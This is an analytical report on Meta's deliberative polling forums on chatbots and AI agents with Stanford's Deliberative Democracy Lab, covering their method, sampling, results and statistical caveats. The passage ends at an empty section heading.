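# Meta's Community Forums on generative AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab

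## What is a Meta Community Forum, and how was the 2023 one run?

A Community Forum is a public deliberation that Meta sponsors on a question about its products or policies. A polling firm recruits a sample of the public, who read about the question, discuss it in small groups, and answer surveys before and after. Three of these forums have dealt with generative AI. In the first, in October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Forums on AI agents, which also carry out actions on a user's behalf, followed in October 2024 and November 2025. Meta lists 887 people from five countries for the 2024 forum and 503 from India and the United States for the 2025 industry-wide forum. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method used in all three, and his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University designs the forums and reports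 their results.

### Deliberative Polling

Fishkin devised the method, Deliberative Polling, in 1988, out of dissatisfaction with ordinary opinion polls. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that the typical poll respondent has barely thought about the question before and knows little that would help in answering it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* calls this "rational ignorance", because one person's opinion has almost no effect on what a government does, so most people have little reason to spend time studying policy trade-offs.

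Fishkin and Luskin want public consultation to combine political equality with deliberation. Political equality means that everyone's preferences count the same, which a random sample achieves by giving everyone the same chance of selection. Deliberation means weighing competing arguments in a civil discussion informed by reasonably accurate facts. Referendums offer a lot of equality but little deliberation. A Deliberative Poll is meant to provide both on a small scale. The organisers survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials, randomly assign them to small groups, let them question experts who disagree, and then ask the original survey questions again.

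The survey before the event measures opinion as an ordinary poll would. The survey afterwards measures what the same people think once they have learned about the issue and argued about it. Fishkin treats the second survey as an estimate of what the whole public would conclude if it had the same opportunity, though nobody can check this directly because the whole public never gets that opportunity. The questions are identical both times, so comparing the answers shows which opinions changed. An unchanged opinion also counts as a result, because people still held it after hearing the counterarguments.

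A citizens' assembly likewise brings a cross-section of the public together to learn and discuss, but its members usually draft and vote on joint recommendations. Participants in a Deliberative Poll draft no recommendations and are not asked to agree. Each person fills in a survey, and the result is a spread of ratings on statements the organisers wrote in advance. This format removes some of the pressure to conform, but it also prevents participants from putting their own proposals to a vote. *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (Harris, 2022), Meta's launch announcement, blurred the difference by referring to participants making "non-binding recommendations".

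### From climate misinformation to chatbots

Meta first tried the idea in 2022, in pilots on misleading climate content with 257 people in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. It ran them with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies research on human behaviour to policy. The next forum, in December 2022, was the first with Stanford's lab and covered bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's term for shared virtual-reality spaces. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, reports that more than 6,300 people in 32 countries took part in the deliberations. In June 2023 Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced a forum on the principles that people want AI systems to follow, in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making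 on Generative AI*. Clegg contrasted it with the company's usual user surveys, which collect impressions from people who may not know the subject.

Sources number these events differently, which can make one forum look like two, so the year of the event is a safer label. The Behavioural Insights Team, which had worked on the climate pilot, calls the 2023 forum the third. It is the second in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, because Stanford's count starts with the metaverse forum. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, in effect follows Stanford's count by treating climate as a pilot and the metaverse forum as the "first full" one. The 2024 forum is then the third Meta forum in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* and the second on generative AI in Stanford CDDRL's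 *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

### The weekend of 28–29 October 2023

Participants answered the first survey before they saw any briefing materials. It contained 44 opinion questions, according to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the data. Each question had a scale from 0 to 10 and a "no opinion" option. A 50-page information pack then explained how chatbots work and what the groups would discuss.

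The agenda consisted of 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, which participants rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that users who know what they are dealing with should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Every proposal came with arguments for and against, and participants also watched video versions of the materials. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that Meta invited to observe, describes one group's discussion of the romance proposal. The first speaker had no objection and mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy, then wondered whether it might be less harmful than prostitution.

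There were two sittings of about three hours, one on how chatbots should give guidance and advice and the other on how they should interact with people. Each began in small groups of roughly ten and ended with a plenary session, in which experts answered the groups' questions. The groups met by video on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which has no human moderator in the room. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, the platform's developers, explain how the software does a moderator's job:

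- **Taking turns.** A participant clicks a button to speak and joins a queue that everyone can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, after which the next person's microphone opens. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, mainly to report a sound problem or ask for an urgent clarification.
- **Prompting quiet members.** After 20 seconds of silence the whole room gets an on-screen encouragement to speak. Someone who has said nothing for a while, typically three minutes, gets a private one, sometimes with an argument from the briefing that the group has neglected.
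- **Handling incivility.** Software scores a live transcript for toxicity and checks it against a list of words. When it flags a remark, or a participant reports someone for abuse, the others in the room vote on the complaint. The result goes to a human supervisor, who can silence or remove the speaker.
- **Moving on.** Any participant can call a private vote on closing a topic, and a majority of those responding carries it. If nobody does, the platform ends most topics once they have run 20% over their allotted time.

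The software does not correct false statements or summarise the discussion, in line with Fishkin's instructions to human moderators. (A fault later kept the prompts to quiet members off people's screens from February 2025 to February 2026, a period that includes the 2025 industry-wide forum.)

Each group spent its last 15 minutes writing questions for the experts. Each member could submit one question. The group ranked and edited the submissions, then ranked them twice more to choose the two it would send forward. A panel of six experts took the groups' questions. After the final plenary session, participants completed the second survey.

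The Democracy Technologies observer saw long silences, because many people had not understood that they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds. Some kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. A human moderator would probably have cleared up that misunderstanding quickly. On whether the lack of one changes the results, Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on this platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three.

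The amount of discussion is a bigger worry. The schedule gave each participant 3.8 hours in small groups, but Gelauff and colleagues record 3,243 hours of actual attendance by 1,602 people. That is about two hours each, a little over half of what was planned, because people missed sessions or left early. (The 1,602 includes everyone with a place in a room; the 1,545 in the published results are those who also completed both surveys.)

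### Who controlled what

Meta sponsored the forum and chose the four countries, all of which have large numbers of Meta users. YouGov, an international polling company, recruited the participants and calculated the weights. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the method, analysed the surveys and published the results in April 2024. The lab developed the platform with another Stanford group, the Crowdsourced Democracy Team.

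Accounts of BIT's role differ. The consultancy says on its own page that it "designed and delivered" the forum, whereas the lab's report says that Stanford directed the design in collaboration with BIT and Meta. The accounts agree more on specific tasks. BIT wrote educational materials to give participants shared background knowledge, and it analysed a sample of the discussions to derive advice for technology companies, while the survey results came from Stanford.

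Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics together with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies. In the method Fishkin (2018) describes, an advisory committee of people with different views puts together the agenda. Meta's departure from this method has left it open to criticism over who gets to pose the questions.

### Who took part, and whom they represent

YouGov surveyed 16,344 people at baseline and asked whether they would be interested in an online deliberation. About a third, 5,476, said yes. Of these, 3,974 received an invitation, and the other 1,502 went into a control group that would complete the surveys without deliberating. In the end, 1,545 people took part, or 38.9% of those invited and 9.4% of those surveyed.

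| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Share of those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |

That was nearly double the target of 200 per country. The lab's report, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), concludes from these numbers that the participants were "highly representative" and that the results are "generalizable to the general population of each country", an argument that depends largely on weighting.

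Weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others'. If young men make up 10% of a country but only 5% of the sample, each young man's answers count double. YouGov weighted the samples to match each population on age and gender, then on education, and repeated these steps until the samples matched on all of them. In the United States it also used race. This is standard practice, and it corrects imbalances in the traits used for weighting.

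Weighting cannot correct for differences in other characteristics. YouGov's panels are opt-in, so everyone interviewed had already volunteered to answer surveys online. Two thirds of them did not express interest in taking part, and most of those invited did not join the final group. If people who are curious about AI were more likely to reach the final group, a 40-year-old woman with a degree who attended may differ from one who did not, and weighting by age, gender or education would not correct for that. There is some reason to suspect this, because about 60% of participants in each country said before deliberating that they had used ChatGPT or something like it, less than a year after its release.

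Fishkin's own standard is stricter. He and Luskin insist on random sampling over self-selection or quotas, because only random sampling gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen and lets researchers calculate a margin of error. They concede that the people who attend a Deliberative Poll are always a self-selected part of the sample, and they address this by comparing those who attend with those who do not. For the 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group, whose members had also said they were interested. That comparison cannot show how either group differs from the 10,868 people who were not interested.

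Before the event, the two groups differed significantly on one to three of 36 proposals in Brazil, Spain and the United States, about as many as chance alone would produce. In Germany they differed on 13. Chang and colleagues point out that the gaps were small (the largest was 1.1 points out of 10) and that both groups leaned the same way each time. But 13 is too many to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the Germans who attended held somewhat different views from other interested Germans, even after weighting.

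Brazil raises a different problem. The report's profile of attendees puts 7.7% of Brazilians at primary schooling or less, which is 26 people out of 336. Its comparison with the control group puts the share at 21.7%, with no explanation for the change. If the higher figure is the weighted one, those 26 people each counted almost three times over, and so did anything unusual about them. (Even that is not wholly satisfying, since the control group, which YouGov weighted by the same procedure, comes out at 13.2%.)

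"Generalizable" is therefore too strong. The sample is surely broader than one from an open call for volunteers, because YouGov approached more than 16,000 people. But the results describe the considered opinions of panel members who were willing to give up part of a weekend, with the group adjusted to resemble their country in age, gender and education. With 336 to 414 people per country, even a perfect random sample would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

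They also describe four countries separately. YouGov recruited each sample independently, each country deliberated in its own language, and Chang and colleagues say that the forum "should be seen as four independent deliberations". An average across all 1,545 participants would not represent any population, because it would give Spain slightly more weight than the United States, which has about seven times as many people.

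## What did the 2023 participants want from chatbots, and did deliberation change their minds?

Participants were much more likely to support a practice if users would know about it. After deliberating, 25% to 38% of participants, depending on the country, favoured letting a chatbot use someone's past conversations without telling them. Support was 78% to 88% when users would know and could view and delete their chat history. The same people rated both versions, so the gap comes from the conditions.

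Chang and colleagues published the results for every proposal. This table gives the share of participants on the supportive side of the 0-to-10 scale before and after the event.

| Proposal (shortened) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, user not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use past conversations, user informed | 78% → 78% | 77% → 74% | 73% → 84% | 67% → 75% |
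| The same, and user can view and delete history | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Use online activity to personalise | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
| The same, with the user's permission | 84% → 83% | 59% → 58% | 72% → 80% | 68% → 71% |
| As human-like as possible, user not informed | 27% → 24% | 17% → 15% | 18% → 19% | 23% → 19% |
| As human-like as possible, user informed | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
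| Use emotional cues, only if user informed | 64% → 68% | 67% → 76% | 58% → 69% | 55% → 61% |
| May give offensive responses if user informed | 56% → 50% | 41% → 42% | 48% → 51% | 45% → 51% |
| Inoffensive and predictable by default | 66% → 73% | 61% → 66% | 68% → 66% | 63% → 67% |
| Limit to friendly companionship, no romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |
| Informed users may do as they like, including romance | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |

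Most of these shares moved by less than ten points, and few proposals went from minority to majority support. An ordinary poll of the same people would have produced much the same ranking. But stable opinions are also results, and German support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship was 78% both before and after deliberation.

### Notice, permission and control

In the survey, informing users meant only "somehow reminding or notifying them" that the chatbot works in a particular way, according to the questions reprinted in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). Chang and colleagues describe several of these results as support for user consent, but a company can notify people without giving them any way to refuse. Only the proposal on online activity mentioned permission. German support for it rose from 32% to 58%, still the lowest of the four countries.

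Almost all participants wanted chatbots to disclose that they are bots (only 3% to 5% thought this unnecessary after deliberating), but opinions differed on how often. After deliberation, the most popular answer in every country was once, at registration (39% to 49%). Americans had narrowly preferred a reminder with every response before the event, but support for this fell from 34% to 19% afterward.

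Majorities of 57% to 65% also wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses that do not rely on personal data, which is in tension with the support for personalisation. In Brazil, 83% favoured using online activity with permission and 61% favoured standardised responses, so at least 44% must have favoured both. Chang and colleagues conclude that people wanted personalisation as an option that users switch on. That is plausible, but participants rated each statement separately and never had to choose between them, so they may also have agreed with each one because it sounded reasonable.

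### Human-like design, emotions and romance

Opinion on human-like design changed most in Spain. When asked in general terms whether chatbots should be human-like, 38% of Spanish participants leaned towards yes before the event and 54% did afterwards. Participants in the other three countries remained divided, with 40% to 48% leaning towards yes.

The emotional-cues proposal is harder to interpret. It promised users "the greatest potential support", and it was only offered with the condition that users be informed, so the results don't show how much that condition mattered. A companion proposal would have let chatbots use conversational tactics to draw out people's deepest thoughts and feelings. German support for it was 56%, 20 points lower than for reading emotional cues.

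Support for romantic uses of chatbots depended heavily on wording. About 37% of participants in each country favoured letting informed users do as they liked with chatbots, "including romantic relationships". Another proposal allowed any use "within legal bounds", whether or not users were informed. Taken literally, that proposal is at least as permissive about romance, yet 64% of Brazilians favoured it, along with 42% to 48% of participants in the other countries. Either the word "romantic" put people off or the word "legal" reassured them.

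Support sometimes rose without opposition falling. German support for the romance proposal rose by 11 points while opposition stayed at 50%, so on balance the new supporters came from people who had been in the middle or had no opinion. Goyal and colleagues report that, across the survey, "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants but barely changed in the control group, from 8.3% to 8.2%.

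Participants also wanted people to be open about using a chatbot for help in their relationships with other people. Between 52% and 62% approved of such help if the other person knew about it, and 18% to 29% approved if the other person didn't.

### Offence, sources and local perspectives

Telling users did much less to make offensive content acceptable. Even if users were told, only 42% to 51% of participants supported allowing it after deliberation. Between 45% and 53% would let a joke-telling character say things that some people find offensive, compared with 33% to 41% for an assistant. Around 70% to 75% wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is.

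Support for globally recognised sources such as the World Health Organization ranged from 65% to 84%. Support for sources from the user's own national organisations was lower in most countries, but rose 7 to 11 points everywhere except Brazil, where it was already 67%. In choosing whose perspectives a chatbot should present, participants cared more about an organisation's human rights record than whether it was local or national. In Germany, 30% favoured drawing on national organisations regardless of their record, and 70% favoured it if views that conflict with human rights or marginalise groups were excluded.

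Based on its sample of the discussions, BIT describes Brazil as an outlier that stressed local perspectives. The survey only partly supports this. Brazilian support for international perspectives fell from 70% to 62%, but Brazilians gave their strongest support (77%) to perspectives "from the country in which they were created". If "they" means the chatbots, that country is often the United States, but the wording is ambiguous and some people may have understood it differently.

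BIT also singles out Spain and Brazil as strongly against romance with chatbots, but the survey found slightly more opposition in Germany. A sample of conversations is useful for learning people's reasons but a poor way to rank countries.

### Age and experience with chatbots

The sharpest age divide was in the United States. Before deliberating, Americans under 45 were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older ones to romantic use, unrestricted legal use and AI help with human relationships. These gaps shrank only slightly after deliberation. In Germany, the 18–24 group became more favourable to offensive and human-like chatbots, moving further from the other age groups.

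People who had already used chatbots were generally more permissive, and again the differences were largest in the United States. Stanford CDDRL reports that users and non-users moved closer together. They generally did, but on offensive content the gap widened in both Brazil and Spain.

These comparisons involve few people. The German 18–24 group had about 28 members. Chang and colleagues also report that Spaniards with only primary schooling were 30 to 40 points less supportive of predictable information chatbots, but that group had four people.

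### How much of the change came from the forum?

People often change their answers when a pollster asks the same question twice. They may have thought about it more, seen something in the news, or simply picked a neighbouring number. The control group shows how much answers change without a forum. Goyal and colleagues found that the control group's ratings moved closer together on 43 of 44 questions.

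Difference in differences subtracts the controls' change from the participants' change:

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

The proposal on using past conversations without informing the user shows why this matters. Ratings are averages out of 10, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

| | Participants | Change | Controls | Change | Difference |
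|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | −1.06 | 5.75 → 5.85 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | −0.91 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | −0.70 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | −0.97 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Support fell by about a point in Brazil, Germany and the United States. In Brazil, support hardly changed in the control group, so the estimated effect of the forum is the whole fall. In the United States, support also fell in the control group, which reduces the estimated effect to about 0.60 points. In Germany, the control group's fall was half as large as the participants', and the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

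Chang and colleagues repeated this for 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 comparisons. Thirty were significant at the 5% level: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If the forum had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance. Ten were significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce one or two. So the forum probably did change some opinions, but a good number of the 30 results may be due to chance, and the evidence for the United States is weak.

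Two of the thirty significant comparisons should not count. They come from one of the 36 "proposals" that is actually a multiple-choice question about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot. Its published averages match what one gets by numbering the four options from 1 to 4 and scoring "don't know" as 5, so they don't measure support. Without that question, 28 of 140 comparisons are significant.

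The best evidence that deliberation changed minds concerns chatbot memory, because four separately recruited samples shifted in the same direction. Compared with controls, participants in every country became less favourable to chatbots using past conversations without telling users, and more favourable to it when users can see and delete their history. Each effect was significant in three of the four countries. On some other subjects, countries moved in opposite directions. For example, support for international perspectives fell significantly in Brazil and rose significantly in Spain.

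### Is the control group a fair comparison?

Ciesla writes in *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* that the control group's purpose is to show that any changes were "a direct result of the deliberative event". This works only if participants would have changed in the same way as the control group had there been no forum.

Random assignment is the usual way to make this likely, and it was probably used here. Goyal and colleagues describe assignment to the two groups as random, while Chang and colleagues write only "assigned". But even if assignment was random, it only determined who was invited. Of those invited, 39% ended up in the participant group, whereas 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up part of a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so the participants were much more strongly self-selected than the controls.

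The standard remedy is to compare everyone invited, whether or not they attended, with the whole control group. That was impossible because the organisers sent the second survey only to invitees who had attended.

In Germany, five of the eight significant effects concern the 13 proposals on which participants and controls already differed before the event. In all five, the initial gap shrank or reversed. On using chatbots to help with human relationships without the other person knowing, German participants barely moved (3.16 to 3.04), while controls fell from 3.88 to 3.31, towards the participants' starting point. This counts as a significant positive effect of the forum because the participants' score fell less than the controls'. But the two groups could equally have started apart, partly by chance, and then drifted together.

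Brazil's result on past conversations is more convincing. The groups there also started 0.67 points apart, but the gap grew to 1.83 points. If the groups had simply drifted together, it would have shrunk.

Another problem is that the t-tests Chang and colleagues report treat participants' answers as independent. People who spend hours in the same small group influence one another, so the tests probably make some effects look more certain than they are.

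A 2021 Deliberative Poll on climate policy, run on the same platform in the United States, had a stronger design than the 2023 forum. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and colleagues, its participants and controls were independent samples from a panel recruited by probability sampling. Participants changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, compared with about 50 of 144 in 2023. Both figures are simple before-and-after counts, and the climate sample of 962 was large enough to detect smaller shifts.

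### More positive about AI?

The most widely repeated result was that participants came to see AI more favourably. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 78% to 82% in Brazil, 56% to 61% in Germany, 66% to 75% in Spain and 50% to 54% in the United States. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* said this suggested that people become more receptive to generative AI the more they talk about it, and recommended public-service announcements and advertising campaigns.

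The published comparison with the control group covers only the 36 proposals, not this question. The rises of 4.1 to 8.8 points are therefore before-and-after changes, and the control group might have shown some or all of the same increase. Discussion was also only one possible cause, since participants read briefing materials and heard experts, and the share who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys.

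After deliberating, more participants also agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. The share rose from 57% to 69% among Americans and from 53% to 64% among Spaniards.

### What participants learned

Both surveys included five factual questions, all answerable from the briefing materials. Scores rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of question and country. The largest gains were on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", that is, to present invented information as fact:

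| Correct answers on "hallucination" | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 25.3% | 32.7% | +7.4 |
| Germany | 39.5% | 60.0% | +20.5 |
| Spain | 29.1% | 45.5% | +16.4 |
| United States | 34.0% | 49.6% | +15.6 |

The German figure seems to be the source of Broxmeyer's misleading claim that participants' "perspectives" changed by as much as 20.5%. Answers on the proposals moved by at most about 16 points.

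The gains are encouraging, but the final scores are low for people whose opinions are supposed to count as informed. A majority answered correctly in only four of the 20 cases. After the event, 21% of Spanish participants and 24% of American participants knew what kind of data large language models train on. Chang and colleagues give no control-group scores here either, although a gain of 20 points is much harder to attribute to answering the same question twice.

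Participants liked the event. In every country, they rated the value of the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10, though these ratings exclude people who dropped out. Democracy Technologies also observed enthusiasm, along with some confusion about why Meta was consulting people and what it would do with their answers.

### Later uses of the data

Averages can hide changes of mind, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Goyal and colleagues therefore looked at whether people's rank order changed. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of people to see whether the one who was more supportive before was still more supportive afterwards. On a typical question, the order held in about 66% of pairs of participants and 69% of pairs of controls. The difference was small but consistent, with the order changing more among participants on 41 of 44 questions.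 Participants' ratings also converged more. Their variance fell by over 10% on 20 questions, compared with six for controls. This analysis compares the same two groups, so who attended could affect these results too.

Why people changed their minds is less clear. Goyal and colleagues could not match the 2023 transcripts cleanly to the survey questions, so they studied a 2021 event involving 38 American colleges and universities. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, especially when speakers backed their views with examples. Even people who had said nothing on the topic tended to move with their group. The finding is a correlation, and some people may have already changed their minds while reading, then voiced their new views in the discussion.

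Hewitt and colleagues used the American results to judge whether chatbots influence people in a healthy way. They had 4,088 Americans discuss proposals, including 34 from the 2023 forum, with one of six AI models. Proposals that had gained support in the forum also tended to gain support after these conversations. People who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern.

The approach assumes that the original shifts show the effect of deliberation. For the forum questions, those shifts come from 393 participants in the United States, the country with the fewest changes distinguishable from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the original polls weakens the comparison, and they warn that results about AI may soon need replacing because the subject is changing so fast.

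## What did the later forums on AI agents find?

Participants in the 2024 and 2025 forums were mostly willing to let AI agents remember things about them and do tasks for them, as long as they could control the memory and approve risky actions first. The 2023 participants had wanted something similar from chatbots, but an agent's mistakes can do more harm. An agent that misunderstands a question about flights might buy the wrong ticket instead of just giving a useless answer, as a chatbot would.

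### The 2024 forum

In October 2024, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. A proactive agent makes suggestions or asks questions without waiting for the user to start. Another 1,033 people formed the control group, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Stanford CDDRL reports that one of Meta's aims was to hear from the Global South, which only Brazil had represented in 2023.

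The agenda had 19 proposals, half as many as the year before. Each country again deliberated separately, and the samples were small. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 271 Indians completed the second survey, after deliberating. The other four countries therefore averaged 154 people each, and the margin of error for a sample that size is about eight percentage points at best.

CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the participants as representative samples of the general population, but its description of the method claims this only for gender. The groups spoke English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which excluded many people, such as Indians who speak only Tamil and Nigerians who speak only Hausa. And nearly 70% of the Turkish participants had used AI before they deliberated.

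The control group seems better matched to the participants than the German one in 2023, whose views differed from the participants' from the start. CDDRL reports that the two groups had similar demographics and attitudes to AI this time. But its brief and the conference abstracts on individual countries report how participants' opinions changed, but not how the control group's did. The changes below therefore compare participants' opinions before and after the forums, without accounting for any change in the control group.

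### Memory and initiative

The forum considered whether an agent should remember past behaviour and preferences by default, ask the user once, or let the user choose what it remembers and change that choice later. Participants preferred the options that gave users an active choice. In India, support for letting users select and update their settings rose by 17.9% (presumably percentage points), more than for any other proposal.

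Most participants in both countries also supported memory by default. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* reports that 82.8% of Nigerians and 58.1% of South Africans supported it after deliberating. Since 90.9% of Nigerians also supported adjustable settings, at least 73.7% must have supported both, so most Nigerians found the default acceptable and thought control improved it. South Africans were more divided about the default, but their support for adjustable settings was also high.

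This proposal and the one from 2023 covered different things, although these figures look far more permissive. In 2023, only a minority favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. The later proposal was about a default, and an agent that remembers everything from the first day could still explain this on its opening screen.

Participants also wanted agents to remind them about personalisation and to explain what data the agents use. In Nigeria, 92.9% supported educating users about data while they are using the agent, which is more demanding than having them accept a privacy policy at registration.

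Participants' views on agents taking initiative depended on what the agent did. They liked agents that ask clarifying questions before answering. For example, an agent asked to suggest a birthday present for a colleague would first ask about the budget. Support for agents that nudge users also grew significantly among Indian participants, and across the forum, fewer participants agreed after deliberating that more proactive agents are intrusive.

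Participants were warier of agents that complete tasks on their own. In Nigeria, 92% agreed that such agents would save users time, but someone can believe that without wanting an agent to act unsupervised. CDDRL found that participants were less comfortable with autonomous agents when users cannot see what the agent is doing. In India, support for autonomy without that transparency fell after deliberation.

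### Culture, emotions and relationships

Participants preferred agents that adapt to a region or culture over standardised ones. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* reports that support for this rose in Saudi Arabia, and Hernandez Marquez's *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* reports significant support for personalised answers over standardised ones. In 2023, by contrast, majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses. Privacy may have been the attraction, because the 2023 proposal described standardised responses as ones that do not rely on personal data.

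The countries differed more on human-like behaviour. Stanford CDDRL announced that participants favoured human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues. In Nigeria, 88.5% of participants supported agents responding to emotional cues if the user knows about it. South Africans were the least supportive, and Serban describes Indians as cautious about human-like interaction and relationships. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists the findings on memory, clarifying questions and cultural tailoring, but not the one on human-like behaviour.

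The 2024 relationship proposals were about help with a user's real-life relationships, such as advice on what to write to a partner. They did not cover romance with an AI, the subject of the most contentious proposal in 2023. As in 2023, participants found such help more acceptable if the other person knew about it. Support for secret help fell in Saudi Arabia, but only slightly in Turkey. Participants also became less likely to agree that AI will make people feel less lonely.

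The accounts differ on gender. CDDRL reports that it had no significant or consistent effect on ratings across the proposals. Yadav found notably higher support among men in Saudi Arabia, and Hernandez Marquez, who also co-wrote the full Stanford report, found the same in Turkey. Both accounts could be right. With about 77 men and 77 women in a country, a gap would usually have to reach 13 to 16 points to be statistically significant, so men could rate many proposals higher without any single gap being significant. In India, opinions differed by age but not by gender.

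### Did participants become more positive about AI?

In November 2025, Meta held a different forum, about AI glasses and other wearables. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 8 to 12 points in four of the five countries and barely changed in South Africa.

| 2024 forum | Before | After | Change (points) |
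|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |

The South African result shows that a weekend of discussing AI doesn't automatically make people like it more. South Africans were the most sceptical at the start, so their scores had the most room to rise. But whatever raised scores elsewhere, whether the briefing materials, the experts or trying the tools, had little effect there.

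Use of AI also rose. In Turkey, the share who had used it went from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants learned some facts about AI, but the technical questions, including one on hallucinations, remained difficult, as in 2023.

### The 2025 industry-wide forum

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States deliberated about how people should use AI agents and where agents are most valuable. Meta was now one of six sponsors. The others were Microsoft, the software company Oracle, the payments company PayPal, the delivery company DoorDash, and Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses.

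The later forums used the same method and online platform but were organised differently. Stanford's lab convened the companies. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, advised them. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the project among those who vetted the briefing materials, along with academics from two Indian institutions and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Some of the vetters also answered participants' questions as experts.

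The forum also drew on a separate Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than a thousand people in different parts of the world. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower.

Having six companies makes it harder for any one to steer the agenda towards its own products, but does less to counter the interests they share. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised the companies better "product market fit", meaning products that more people want to buy, as well as trust from users and progress towards industry standards. In the same announcement, a PayPal executive hoped the forum would help shape "agentic commerce", in which agents shop and pay for people. Both of the forum's guiding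 questions assume that people will use agents and find some value in them. Someone who wants no agents at all could still rate every proposal low, but the agenda wasn't designed around that position.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* and the Stanford announcement report the same main findings. Participants supported using agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent protected their privacy and left them in control, for example by asking for approval before completing an action. They consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent.

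In both countries, participants also preferred culturally adapted agents to standardised ones. They wanted the agent to learn about their culture by asking them, rather than by guessing from their location or language. The 2024 result showed support for adaptation but left open how the agent should adapt. Guessing is easy to get wrong, since a Hindi speaker in Chicago may follow Indian customs, American ones or some of each.

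Neither account gives percentages, so "cautious" could mean that 30% supported agents for financial tasks or that 55% did, and "more open" could describe a shift of five points or of forty. The accounts also don't mention a control group, although the wearables forum held the same month had one. Most of the published findings describe where opinion ended up, and a control group matters less for those than for claims that deliberation changed opinion. But a company would need to know the size of the majorities to use the findings to decide, say, whether approval should be compulsory or just the default.

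### What can the three forums be compared on?

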